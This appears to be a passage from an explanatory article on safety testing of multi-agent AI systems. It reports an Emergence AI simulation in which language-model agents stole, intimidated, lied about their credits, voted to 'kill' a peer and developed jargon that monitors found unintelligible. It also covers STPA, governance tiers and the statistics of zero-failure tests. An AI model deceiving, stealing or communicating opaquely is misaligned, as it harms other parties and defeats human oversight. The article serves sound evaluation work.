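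| Model | Agents alive at the end, own world | Crimes, own world | Violations per 100 actions, own world | Violations per 100 actions, mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The Grok agents all died within about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules but didn't do enough to stay alive. In the mixed world, three agents survived.

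The crime counts come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's own account of the study. It emphasises that Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but turned to intimidation and theft when mixed with other models. However, according to Akkil and colleagues, the two Claude agents in the mixed world committed only three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. Grok agents changed far more, committing fewer violations in the mixed world than among themselves. The study compared groups of copies of one model with a mixed group, so it tested neither model alone.

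Even the Grok result is uncertain, because agents running the same model in the same world could behave very differently. The three Gemini agents in the mixed world had violation rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%. Crime there rose quickly, then levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, according to the company's account. The deaths are a simpler explanation than restraint, which Akkil and colleagues suggest as a possible reason. The two sources also give different totals, 352 crimes in one and 237 violations in the other.

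Emergence AI says it ran each world several times with similar overall outcomes, but it reports one run of each and makes no causal claims. Akkil and colleagues say they release the prompts, settings and logs for the reported runs, but they don't promise the logs of the repeats, which outsiders would need to check how consistent the outcomes were. Independent replication would be especially valuable because the company builds agent systems for businesses and uses the results to argue for formally verified safety measures.

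The study provides more evidence about rules in prompts than about structured interfaces. The instructions prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the software still included a tool for each. Removing those tools would have made the crimes impossible, and Akkil and colleagues recommend this kind of restriction. It wouldn't have prevented lying, though. The Claude world had no crimes, so a test that counted only crimes would have given it a perfect score, but it had the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases. In almost all of them, agents asked for credits and claimed to have none when the credit records showed that they had some.

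Checking the records was important because the language model that looked for deception was unreliable. It flagged 28 cases in the mixed world, and the records confirmed only 12. Some of the false alarms were true reports of another agent's theft.

### The second round

In September 2026, the company published a second round with newer models and staged emergencies, such as phishing attacks and false information. Barkley's *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (2026) reports that in one scenario, agents accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. Outcomes again differed widely. According to La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, the world running Grok 4.3 died out on the fourth day, while the researchers observed the other worlds for 16 days.

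Agents also developed jargon that makes testing harder. In the mixed world, "cold read" came to mean an independent check to settle a dispute. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения* reports that other language models judged 40% of messages in the Gemini world, 35% in the OpenAI world and 30% in the Claude world to be unintelligible. The researchers note that shared jargon isn't evidence that the agents meant to hide anything. Still, even with a complete log, testers may not be able to tell what the agents were doing.

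### Starting from the accident

Engineers can start with the outcomes they want to prevent and work backwards, rather than trying combinations and waiting for a failure. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis method based on Leveson's accident model, takes this approach. Engineers first list the unacceptable losses and the system states that could lead to them. They then diagram who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, they ask when it would be dangerous to take it, omit it, take it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might behave in one of these dangerous ways, including reasons that involve no broken part.

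In the milk example, one dangerous state is that orders far exceed what customers want. The control action is an order, and the feedback is the number of boxes delivered. Raising an order is dangerous when the warehouse itself is short of milk. A program might do this because a small delivery looks the same whether the shop ordered too little or the warehouse ran low. The engineers could then add a field that reports a general shortage, and forbid programs to raise their orders while it is set. They would have found the runaway ordering without testing any of the $10^{20}$ possible combinations of orders.

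But STPA depends on the engineers' drawing of the system. If they don't know that two agents can reach the same message board, they won't ask what happens when the agents use it. STPA also doesn't give the probability of an accident, so it is better for choosing tests than for replacing them.

Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Germany have developed Agentology, a notation for drawing diagrams of groups of AI agents. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* described it in January 2026. Some diagrams show how agents, people and their surroundings are connected, and others show how the process changes over time. The researchers use the diagrams to look for recurring patterns, such as agents that learn from each other's outputs until quality declines, or groups that keep reinforcing the same limited information.

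Two scenarios illustrate how harm could develop, but not how often it would. One is an electricity grid with agents at every level, from households to cross-border trade. The other is a welfare system in which many separate assessments build up into a lasting score for each person. In the grid scenario, a diagram can reveal a loop between household agents and electricity prices, but engineers still have to measure how strongly the agents respond to know whether the loop is stable.

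### Who can test the whole system

All of these methods assume that someone has access to the whole system. In a report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) divide systems into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations use a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

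If one company owns the ten shops and the warehouse, it can run all the programs together, change the order of their messages and replace the programs one at a time. If the shops belong to competitors, none of them can do this alone, so they would have to agree on a joint test and perhaps on what each must disclose after a failure. If any shop on the internet can order from the warehouse, some future participants may not exist yet, so nobody can test the full group in advance. The warehouse can still test its own response to strange orders and limit how much it accepts.

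Reid and colleagues similarly argue that controls in general move further out of a single organisation's reach with each tier. For each risk they examine, they identify who is in a position to act, and they find that for some risks nobody is. They describe these gaps for policymakers but don't recommend particular policies.

### What a passed test allows

The number of independent runs limits what a test can show. If a system completes $n$ runs without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

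$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \quad \text{for large } n.$$

After 300 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 1%. After five such runs it could be 45%, and after one it could be 95%. The thousands of actions within a run don't count as separate tests, because each can influence the next. One peaceful run of a simulated town is therefore weak evidence that the next run will be peaceful.

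The result also applies only to the failures that testers looked for and to conditions like those in the test. A warehouse that passed 300 runs with ten shops may reasonably continue with the same ten shops, programs and range of demand, if it can tolerate a failure rate of 1%. It can't assume the result holds for a hundred shops, since groups of language models can behave differently at different sizes. It also can't assume that one of the shops' programs is safe to use elsewhere, because the other programs may have been compensating for its mistakes. A new model, prompt, tool or trading partner is a reason to test again, even if every message still passes the same schema.
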